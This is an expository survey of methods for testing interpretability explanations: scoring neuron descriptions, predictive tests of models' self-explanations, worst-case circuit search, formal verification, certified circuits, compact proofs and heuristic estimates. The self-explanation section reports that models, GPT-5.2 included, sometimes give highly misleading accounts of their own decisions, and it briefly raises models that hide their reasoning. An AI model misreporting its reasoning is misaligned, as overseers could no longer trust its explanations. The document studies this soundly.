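Suppose a neuron responds to reports of battles. A researcher uses a collection of 100,000 sentences, of which 4,000 contain a date. The sentences that activate the neuron most strongly all happen to begin with a date, so the explainer produces the description "fires on dates". The neuron activates on 1,000 sentences in the collection, and 400 of those contain a date.

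| Sentences tested | Number | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 that activate the neuron most | 50 | 50 (100%) |
| All that activate the neuron | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |
| All that contain a date | 4,000 | 400 (10%) |
| The whole collection | 100,000 | 95,800 (95.8%) |

The recall is 40% and the precision is 10%, which gives an F1 score of 0.16. The description is wrong about all 3,600 near misses, which are the sentences with a date and no activation. Its accuracy on the whole collection is 95.8%, but the description "never fires" would be right 99% of the time.

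A test on five top sentences and five random ones would probably find nothing wrong. The chance that the description gets all ten right is 0.958⁵, or about 81%.

### Checking the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 scores drop when a description gets worse. It started with correct labels for the inputs that contain a neuron's concept, then either deleted half of them at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or added an equal number of random extra labels, to imitate one that is too broad. A score passed if both changes lowered it for more than 90% of neurons, on real networks and in simulations.

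Only five scores passed, including F1, ordinary correlation and intersection over union. Intersection over union divides the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one. For "fires on dates" it is 400/4,600, or about 9%. Plain accuracy failed because, as in the example, most inputs neither fit the description nor activate the neuron, and these inputs dominate the result.

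The choice of test inputs matters as much as the formula. Extra labels lowered the correlation for 99.9% of real neurons on a random sample, but for only 60.3% when half the sample consisted of top-activating inputs, as in the original GPT-4 scoring. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains why Huang and colleagues found such low F1 scores for descriptions with high correlations.

They also warn against relying only on texts written to fit the description, because such texts can't reveal activating inputs that the description leaves out. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write some texts that should activate a feature according to its description and others that should not, then uses the difference in average activation as the score. This can expose a description that is too broad, but a similar score failed the missing-labels check.

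### Current practice

Many researchers now sample weaker activations as well as the strongest ones. EleutherAI's software, for example, samples from ten bands of activation strength, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that descriptions based only on the strongest activations are specific but miss weaker ones, while descriptions based on the whole range can become too broad.

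*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) used a fairly careful version of the procedure on features learned by sparse autoencoders. It used separate articles for writing and testing the descriptions, and took activating examples from every quarter of the activation range. Some of the inactive texts were random, and others were hard negatives, which activate a similar feature but not the described one. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the reader rates a randomly chosen activating text above a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

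For randomly chosen features in eight language models, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.83 with random negatives, but only 0.64 to 0.71 with hard negatives. In Gemma 2 9B, the AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.675. The descriptions often captured a feature's general topic but not what distinguishes it from its neighbours. AUC also failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks on rare concepts, so also reporting precision at the feature's natural frequency would help.

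A single score for a feature may not mean much, however. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the whole procedure for the same features while changing one choice at a time. They measured reliability as

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

which is close to 1 if each feature keeps its score and close to 0 if repeated scores for one feature differ as much as scores for different features. When they drew a new ten texts from the top 100, reliability ranged from −0.08 to 0.35 across four scores and two models (estimates can fall slightly below zero). Averages over many features hid this: on one model, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. Comparing the wording of the descriptions didn't reveal the problem either, since they remained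 similar when the scores changed.

Part of this instability is probably sampling noise, because the detection score used only ten activating and ten inactive texts per feature. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw of texts and being cautious about scores with a reliability below 0.5. This matters most to anyone who picks the best-scoring features for further study.

Even an accurate description may not reveal anything the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, and especially in the larger models, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the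 trained models. A random network still carries information about which word it received, and its features mostly responded to one or a few particular words, so a description such as "the word 'Tuesday'" can be accurate.

Heap and colleagues therefore recommend a randomised network as a routine baseline. Another useful control is to assign descriptions to the wrong neurons. When Huang and colleagues did this, the mismatched descriptions had an average F1 of zero, so the real ones, despite their errors, did contain information about their own neurons.

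Researchers do not yet seem to have tested whether a description carries over to a different kind of text. Van der Ben and colleagues used web text, Wikipedia and computer code, but they wrote new descriptions for each collection. A researcher could measure the generalisation gap by writing a description for one collection and scoring it unchanged on the others. Given the BERT result, this check should be standard. A feature that never activates on computer code needs separate treatment, because a researcher cannot measure recall without activations.

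### Explanations that a model gives of its own answers

People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. Such an explanation is useful if it helps them predict the model's answers to related questions. Mayne and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with the pairs of similar real records described earlier. The target model answered a question about the first record and explained its answer. Another language model, the predictor, was given that question and answer and predicted the target model's answer for the second record, once without the explanation and once with it.

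Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6/20, or 30%. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made predictions worse.

The study covered 18 models from five families, including leading models of the time such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 7,000 pairs came in equal numbers from seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas in traffic. Every question had two possible answers, and both appeared as correct answers among the records related to each original question. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results over five predictors.

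Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11 to 37%. But 5 to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second answer wrong after reading them. The rate was highest for the smallest models, and it was 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

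Some predictions fail because models sometimes answer the same question differently on another try. For Qwen3-32B, one of the models, a predictor that knew the most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The predictive gain was larger with the models' own explanations in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but the advantage is small. For the Qwen 3 family, the gain was 34.2% with the model's own explanations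 and 31.2% with the substitutes, so the substitutes provided about nine tenths of the benefit. The gain is therefore much better evidence that explanations are useful than that they reflect how the model reached its answer.

The test covers small, natural changes to a question, including two features changing together. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they varied the maximum number of changed features. Results on one subject may not hold for another. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, and for some models and datasets there was no measurable gain. Anyone relying on a model's explanations of loan decisions should therefore run the test on loan applications and check which changes cause the most trouble. In the breast cancer data, explanations were more often highly misleading when the two patients differed in whether they had received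 radiation therapy.

Pairs drawn from one dataset can't show whether an explanation still helps with unfamiliar kinds of cases. Extending the score to free-text answers is an open problem. It is also unknown whether the results apply to a model that is trying to hide its reasoning, because the models in this study had no clear incentive to misreport it.

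## Look for the worst case, by search and by proof

Averages can hide the inputs on which an explanation fails badly. For example, the language models' explanations of their own answers helped on average but were sometimes highly misleading.

Researchers can search for inputs where an explanation fails, or try to prove that a given region of inputs contains none. A search works on any model they can run, but finding nothing may only mean that the search was too weak. A proof would rule out failures throughout the region, though so far this has worked only for very small networks.

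### Searching for prompts that break a circuit

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases of three published circuits. Two were the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. The third, in a four-layer network, completes the documentation ("docstring") of a Python function by naming the next parameter that the text hasn't described yet.

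For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts. They ran the circuit on all million pairs, replacing every signal outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence from the full model's output. They then repeated the test with matched pairs, as in the original datasets. For IOI, both prompts in a matched pair mention the same place and object.

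| Circuit | Pairs | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the full model is almost certain of one answer, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means a probability of about 1 in 7,000.

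The prompts in the worst matched cases look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. In all ten of the worst matched cases the paper lists, the circuit predicted the giver's name as the receiver.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many bad IOI cases involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that romantic contexts activate parts of the model outside the circuit. When they grouped all the prompts by object, these two objects did especially badly at the extremes. The list of the ten worst unmatched cases is weaker evidence. Six of them involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six are the same prompt with different corrupted prompts, and the other four cases involve a basketball.

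On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst unmatched cases shared one corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit often answered "file" even though the word did not appear in the real prompt. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. In its ten worst unmatched cases, it gave the same top answer as the model. With matched pairs, the model's top end year for something that began in 1520 was 1530, while the circuit's was 1521, which is also valid.

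Allowing any pair raised the average divergence on IOI from 0.59 to 5.15. This harsher test is a fair test of the published algorithm, because the algorithm uses only the names, so the place and object in the corrupted prompt shouldn't matter. But combining signals from two different scenes also puts the circuit in conditions that never occur in the intact model, so the matched results are better evidence about what the circuit itself leaves out.

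The search was only a large random sample, which can bound a high percentile of the divergence but not its maximum. The IOI prompts also used only eight objects. A gradient-based search, like the one Bushnaq and colleagues used to train their decomposition, might find much worse cases.

Rare failures matter most when something is optimising against the explanation. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of developers who edit a reward model, which grades another model's behaviour during training. If the edit relies on an incomplete circuit, training may push the graded model towards situations where the edit fails. They acknowledge this is speculation for now.

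### Proving that a circuit matches the model over a region

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the search with a proof. They use a neural network verifier, a program that determines whether any input in a region can produce an output with a stated property. They define two guarantees.

An input-robust circuit stays close to the model on every input z in the region:

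|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ

Here δ is the tolerance, and the parts outside the circuit stay at fixed values such as zero. For example, the two-unit network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, and a circuit might keep only the first unit. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, the circuit and the network agree exactly. For x between −0.1 and 0.3, they differ by up to 0.1, so a verifier would reject the circuit at a tolerance of 0.05. Testing ten random points from this second range would miss the violation about a quarter of the time.

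A patching-robust circuit stays close to the model for any values of the ablated parts that the network could produce on some input in the region. In the example, the second unit's output ranges from 0 to 0.1 over inputs between −0.1 and 0.3. At x = 0.2, the circuit can therefore return anything from 0.2 to 0.3, while the network returns 0.2.

Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. In the example, when x is between 0.5 and 1.5, each output also ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. These ranges alone show only that the outputs differ by at most 1. Tracking both outputs as functions of the shared input x shows that the difference is zero.

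For patching robustness, the circuit half runs on the fixed input x, while the full-network half runs on a variable input z from the region and supplies the values for the circuit's ablated parts.

### Finding a circuit that passes

The search for such a circuit is simple:

1. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
2. Take the components one at a time, from the last layer back to the first.
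3. Ask the verifier whether the circuit would still pass without this component. If so, delete it. Otherwise, or if the verifier runs out of time, keep it.

The final circuit always passes, but it may be larger than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for inputs between 0 and 1. Deleting any one of the three terms changes the output, so the search keeps all three, even though deleting the first two together would change nothing.

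Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components never makes a passing circuit fail. They show that a test combining both guarantees has this property if the region for the ablated parts includes the region for the inputs, and if every mixture of activations from different inputs can also be produced by some single input. The last condition is hard to meet. Even the absolute-value network violates it on a region with both positive and negative numbers, because no input activates both units at once.

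They compared the verified search with an ordinary one that checks the circuit only on the images themselves. Each circuit had to cover three images and every small change to their pixels within a limit. Of the four networks, one classifies photographs, one handwritten digits and one traffic signs, and the fourth helps to steer a taxiing aircraft.

| Network | Components | Ordinary circuits that were input-robust | Average size, ordinary | Average size, verified | Time for the verified search |
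|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft (TaxiNet) | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second on average. All the verified circuits are robust by construction, and they are only slightly larger.

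Results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by replacing the ablated parts with zeros or averages were patching-robust. These figures exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which were 31% of the total on CIFAR-10. On the CIFAR-10 network, the verified search took 90 minutes and kept 65.6 of the 72 components on average, so the circuit was hardly simpler than the network.

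The regions are also small. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 0.015 per pixel, which people can barely see. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits were robust, and the verified ones grew to 28.8 of the 31 components. A guarantee over a large region may only be possible for a circuit that includes almost every component.

The paper's statement that even infinitesimal changes break ordinary circuits is too strong, since 74% of those on CIFAR-10 were robust at the smallest limit tested. The results also depend on how closely a circuit must match the model. In the main MNIST test, the circuit's logit for the right digit had to stay within 2 of the model's. When the circuit only had to keep the right digit sufficiently far ahead of the runner-up, 73% of ordinary circuits passed. A fairer baseline method would also test each circuit on the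 most damaging pixel changes that a quick search could find. This wouldn't guarantee robustness, but it might close much of the gap with a fraction of the computation.

### Certifying that the search would find the same circuit again

A proof about one circuit does not tell researchers whether a slightly different discovery sample would have given them another. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, first released in February 2026, address this problem with a wrapper around any circuit search. With their usual settings for images, it works like this:

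1. Take a discovery sample, such as photographs of crocodiles, and delete each photograph with a probability of 60%.
2. Run the circuit search on the photographs that remain, and repeat both steps 1,000 times.
3. Keep the components that the search selects in more than 95% of runs, with a margin for chance. Leave out the rest, including the undecided ones.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone adds a photograph to the sample. In 60% of runs, step 1 deletes it again and the search receives the same photographs as before. The addition can therefore change how often a component appears by at most 40 percentage points, and a component that appeared in more than 95% of runs will still appear in more than 55%. With r edits and a deletion probability of p, step 1 removes every trace of the edits with a probability of p^r, so

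frequency after r edits ≥ frequency before − (1 − p^r)

The component keeps its majority as long as the right-hand side is at least one half. If the threshold is τ, this gives

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit (an addition, removal or replacement). Covering five edits at the same threshold would require deleting about 89% of the sample in each run, which is practical only for large samples. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits.

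The paper describes the certified circuit as unchanged by such edits, which seems slightly stronger than this calculation supports. For example, a search might always select a certain component unless one particular photograph is present. Adding that photograph could lower the component's frequency from 100% to 60%. The component would keep its majority but no longer meet the 95% threshold, so repeating the procedure would leave it out.

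The guarantee concerns edits to the sample, not new kinds of input, but Anani and colleagues also ran the circuits on shifted data. They found a circuit for each of 100 classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier, using ordinary ImageNet photographs. They then set everything outside the circuit to zero and measured how often it recognised its own class:

| Images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
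|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Degraded images (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Objects in unusual conditions (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Images that fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

Anani and colleagues conclude that certified circuits generalise much better. But the table reports the circuits' accuracy, not their fidelity to the model. On ImageNet-A, a set of circuits is right on 94% of the images and the model on 7%, so the circuits would mispredict the model's answer on at least 87% of them. The test also runs the crocodile circuit only on images of crocodiles, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. For each dataset, the table gives the accuracy at whichever circuit size worked best.

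The results suggest that the model contains enough information to recognise many of these images, but that other components override it. Pictures of what the components respond to fit this reading. For digital watches, certified components responded to watch faces, while many of the undecided ones responded to hands and wrists. A full explanation of the model's mistakes would have to include the components that cause them.

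Searching again on the shifted images gives better evidence of stability. Certified circuits from the two searches generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, although on one of the four shifted datasets the overlap varied widely from class to class for both kinds.

### Proving accuracy from an understanding of the model

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation to prove a claim about every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so all of them can be tested. On average, the models get 99.92% of them right.

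The researchers then worked out how the models do it. The single attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each increase of one. It copies the number that receives the most attention, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

A proof combines a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a model's weights with a mathematical argument that the result is valid for any weights. A wrong explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee. It only makes the guarantee weaker, because the program uses the worst case wherever the explanation has a gap. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most damaging values.

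The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. If no single wrong number can make the model answer wrongly, a mixture of wrong numbers can't either. For the input 12, 40, 7, 23, the proof only has to check inputs such as 12, 40, 12, 23 and 7, 40, 7, 23, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. This reduces the number of cases from about 64⁴ to about 64³.

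Even shorter proofs divide the calculation into parts and find the worst case for each part separately, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes 10 in situation A and 0 in situation B, while another contributes about 0 in A and about 10 in B, give or take 1. The total is always at least 9. Adding the separate minimums gives 0 + (−1) = −1, because it combines the first part's minimum, which occurs in B, with the second part's minimum, which occurs in A. If the researcher first moves the second part's averages (0 and 10) into the first part, the first part is always 10, the remainder of the second is at least −1, and the bound is 9.

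| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Find the worst case for each part, after moving the averages | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Find the worst case for each part, without moving the averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

A shorter proof takes more understanding of the model but gives a weaker bound on its accuracy. Trying every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding, so both the proof's length and its bound matter when judging an explanation. The paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations on accuracy and simplicity together. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that these grades track faithfulness. Several of their shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number.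 Even with the same type of proof, they could prove higher accuracy for models that came closer to meeting this assumption.

The result still describes an average. A minimum accuracy of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 17 million inputs, whereas a typical model gives about 13,000.

The main obstacle is that real weights never match an explanation exactly, and the errors have no known structure. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they usually add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless we know how they combine. In these models, the matrix that determines attention is almost as simple as the explanation assumes. But when the researchers simplified each of the matrices that produce it and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof became worthless. In another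 case, a crude bound on the errors in one minor part of the model reduced the proven accuracy to 0.0003%, while a more careful bound gave 63.3%.

These models have a single layer and lack some standard parts of a language model, such as MLPs. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why their small errors don't accumulate.

### Estimating instead of proving

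The Alignment Research Center, which funded this work, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long run. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although it would be very surprising if they weren't.

The group proposes heuristic explanations, which assume there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out and give a best estimate on that basis. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can change when someone finds more structure. A heuristic explanation of the four-number model gave estimates much closer to its true accuracy than the proven minimums were.

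To judge these explanations, the group uses surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both are measured in bits. The first counts what the explanation takes as given. The second is the sum of log₂(1/p) over the observations, where p is the probability that the explanation gives to each observation.

The group's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. If TRUE and FALSE were equally likely for each combination, this result would have 256 bits of surprise. It takes one bit to specify that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

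| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, that every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation shows that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other half, so one of them must be TRUE. Unlike the earlier explanations, this one is a proof. Someone who had stopped at the second row would have expected FALSE a quarter of the time, so the accuracy of an estimate depends on how thoroughly one has searched for structure.

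This accounting also applies to lookup tables, which earlier sections treated as failed explanations. A table of all 256 outputs would take 256 bits to state, which is no better than having no explanation. But if a network has memorised unrelated facts, there may be no shorter explanation, and the group then accepts a lookup table as good enough.

The Alignment Research Center's explanations may not help people directly. According to the center's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to understand. An algorithm would use it to estimate how the network behaves on average.

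The group's latest results, from May 2026, show that such estimates can beat testing in a simple setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input. In the absolute-value network, for example, if x follows the standard bell curve, a textbook formula gives each unit an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so the network's average output is about 0.80. Testing 100 random inputs would typically give an answer off by about 0.06.

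The exact calculation takes too much computation in deeper networks, so the method describes the signals at each layer by their averages, their correlations and sometimes further terms that measure how far they depart from a bell curve. It then uses these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than random testing with the same amount of computation, and this held as that amount varied over a ten-million-fold range. Its squared error was sometimes more than 100 times smaller.

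Its advantage grew as events became rarer, and random testing is weakest for rare events. Wu and colleagues hope developers could eventually train models on such estimates and greatly reduce the risk of rare catastrophic behaviour.

However, these networks had random weights. Training creates structure, so an estimate that assumes no structure could be badly wrong for a trained network. Finding that structure is the difficult part of the programme. The theoretical results are also averages over random networks, so they don't guarantee that the estimate is accurate for any particular network.

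### What the guarantees cover, and how far they scale

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case search | The explanation fails on these inputs | Whether worse inputs exist | GPT-2 small, 124 million weights |
| Verified circuits | The circuit stays within a tolerance of the model throughout a region | Everything outside the region | Image classifier, about 270,000 weights |
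| Certified circuits | A few edits to the sample can't outvote the selected components | Whether the circuit matches the model | GPT-2 small |
| Compact proofs | The model's accuracy over all inputs is at least a stated figure | Which of the uncertified inputs the model gets wrong | Transformer with about 8,300 weights |
| Heuristic estimates | A best guess of the average output or of a rare event's probability | Any effect of structure that nobody has found | Random network, about 330,000 weights |

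Certified circuits scale to large networks because their guarantee is about the search procedure, so nothing has to be proved about the network itself. Reusing calculations between runs keeps the total computation to about 2.4 times that of a single search. To scale, verified circuits need better verifiers. Current ones can handle some image networks with millions of weights but still have difficulty with transformers. Compact proofs are the furthest from scaling. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word inputs, so even a proof that removed most of the cases would leave far too many to check.

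Worst-case search is therefore the most practical of these checks for a language model in use today. Researchers can apply it to the prompts that matter most, then report the worst inputs they found and how hard they searched.

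## Use the explanation to forecast behaviour on unseen inputs

The most direct way to test an explanation is to write down what it implies about the model's behaviour on a new kind of input before running the model. A researcher who sees the outputs first can often interpret the explanation to fit them.

### Two rules that agree on every training string

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is valid (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*). Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule requires only that a string have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

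| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Valid | Valid | Training and familiar tests |
|)) | Invalid | Invalid | Training and familiar tests |
|)( | Valid | Invalid | Unfamiliar test only |

The networks had one to three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. All got at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kind right. Sixty-six networks accepted all 1,000 unfamiliar strings, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, which is close to the nesting rule, but only three of those networks rejected them all.

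Eighteen one-layer networks followed neither the counting rule nor the nesting rule. They accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This shortcut would be right on only about 75% of familiar strings, so something else in these networks must override it there. Testing more familiar strings would never have revealed the shortcut, and forecasts from either rule would have been wrong.

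Li and colleagues suspect the shortcut is left over from early training. All 18 networks had trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts a network no longer needs. Many of the one-layer networks that ended up counting also seemed to use the shortcut earlier in training.

### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues forecast which rule a network would follow by examining its attention heads on familiar strings only. They looked at the heads at the end of the string, where the network produces its output. They call a bracket a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to and including that bracket, as at the third and fourth brackets of "()))". A head tracks violations if it cleanly separates them from the other brackets by giving them either more attention or less. If a network had a head that did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings, they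 forecast that the network would follow the nesting rule.

One-layer networks had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no detectable head of this kind, so the forecast missed them.

Li and colleagues also compared the forecast with one that used only the network's depth, number of heads and weight decay, and nothing from inside the network. They scored both by AUC-ROC, which here is the chance that a nesting network ranks above a non-nesting one. Guessing would score 0.5.

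| Basis of the forecast | Networks with familiar training settings | Networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For networks trained like the ones already studied, knowing only the training settings would have given better forecasts than looking inside the networks. Looking inside helped when the settings were new. That case is more useful, but only six combinations of settings produced both kinds of network and could be scored.

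### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues then tested whether these heads cause the behaviour they predict. They made every head spread its attention evenly and measured how the networks' behaviour changed on unfamiliar strings. Violation-detecting heads always attend to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends with a surplus of closing brackets, and otherwise attend to the remaining brackets. Both types were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. Flattening attention made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the rule less, but made networks with sign-matching heads follow it more, so the sign-matching heads had been weakening the behaviour they predicted.

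Li and colleagues got this result by sorting the heads by what they did on the unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. A quarter of the heads that looked sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as a forecaster would have to, flattening either type tended to weaken the nesting rule, which is less paradoxical than the headline result.

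Ablations on familiar strings would have predicted these results poorly. Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects of ablation on familiar and unfamiliar strings correlated at just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

### The same test on English questions

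A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. The network should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main clause's auxiliary both give this result, because the two were always the same word in the training data. They are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

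Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the main auxiliary just before the question begins, and found one in 59 networks. Forecasting that these networks would follow the main-clause rule gave a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85, for an F1 score of 0.80. But these figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks followed that rule, so forecasting it for every network would also give an F1 score of 0.80. The AUC-ROC of 0.76 on networks not used for fitting is better evidence that the heads carry some information about which rule a network follows.

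It is also unclear why the forecast works. On the training sentences, a head that attends to the main auxiliary has the same attention pattern as one that attends to the first auxiliary, so the pattern is not evidence for one rule over the other. Ablating the heads changed the networks' preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

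Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and predicted whether each of its answers was correct. They used five tasks for which earlier research had identified at least part of the mechanism, and two kinds of unfamiliar prompt for each:

| Task | Intermediate value in the mechanism | Example of a shift |
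|---|---|---|
| Find the name that isn't repeated | Whether it came first or second | Names of Chinese poets |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Whether it passes each limit | Typing errors |
| Name a city's country | The country | Example cities all from Suriname |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | The position of the chosen option | An extra option claiming that A is correct |
| Refuse questions about Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer book passages |

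Their more successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the intermediate value in the usual way:

1. On familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, use interchange interventions to find the place that holds the intermediate value.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and copy the signals from that place.
3. Insert them into runs on several familiar prompts.
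4. Score the share of these runs whose output changes as the intermediate value implies.

Suppose the new prompt names two poets and the model answers with the second. If the mechanism is working, the signals copied from this run mean "second name". Inserting them into a familiar prompt about Anna and Tom should make the model answer "Tom", even if the right answer is "Anna". If nine of ten familiar prompts switch to their second name, the score is 0.9 and the answer about the poets is probably right. If only five do, the signal is unclear and the answer is suspect. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new prompt, but a model that clearly computes the wrong value could also score high.

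Value probing uses signals from the same place in the model. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on familiar prompts to read the intermediate value from those signals. On a new prompt, the score was the classifier's confidence in the most likely value. If the classifier gives "second" a probability of 97%, the model's answer is probably right, while 55% suggests a mistake. This method needs only part of a run, so it takes less compute.

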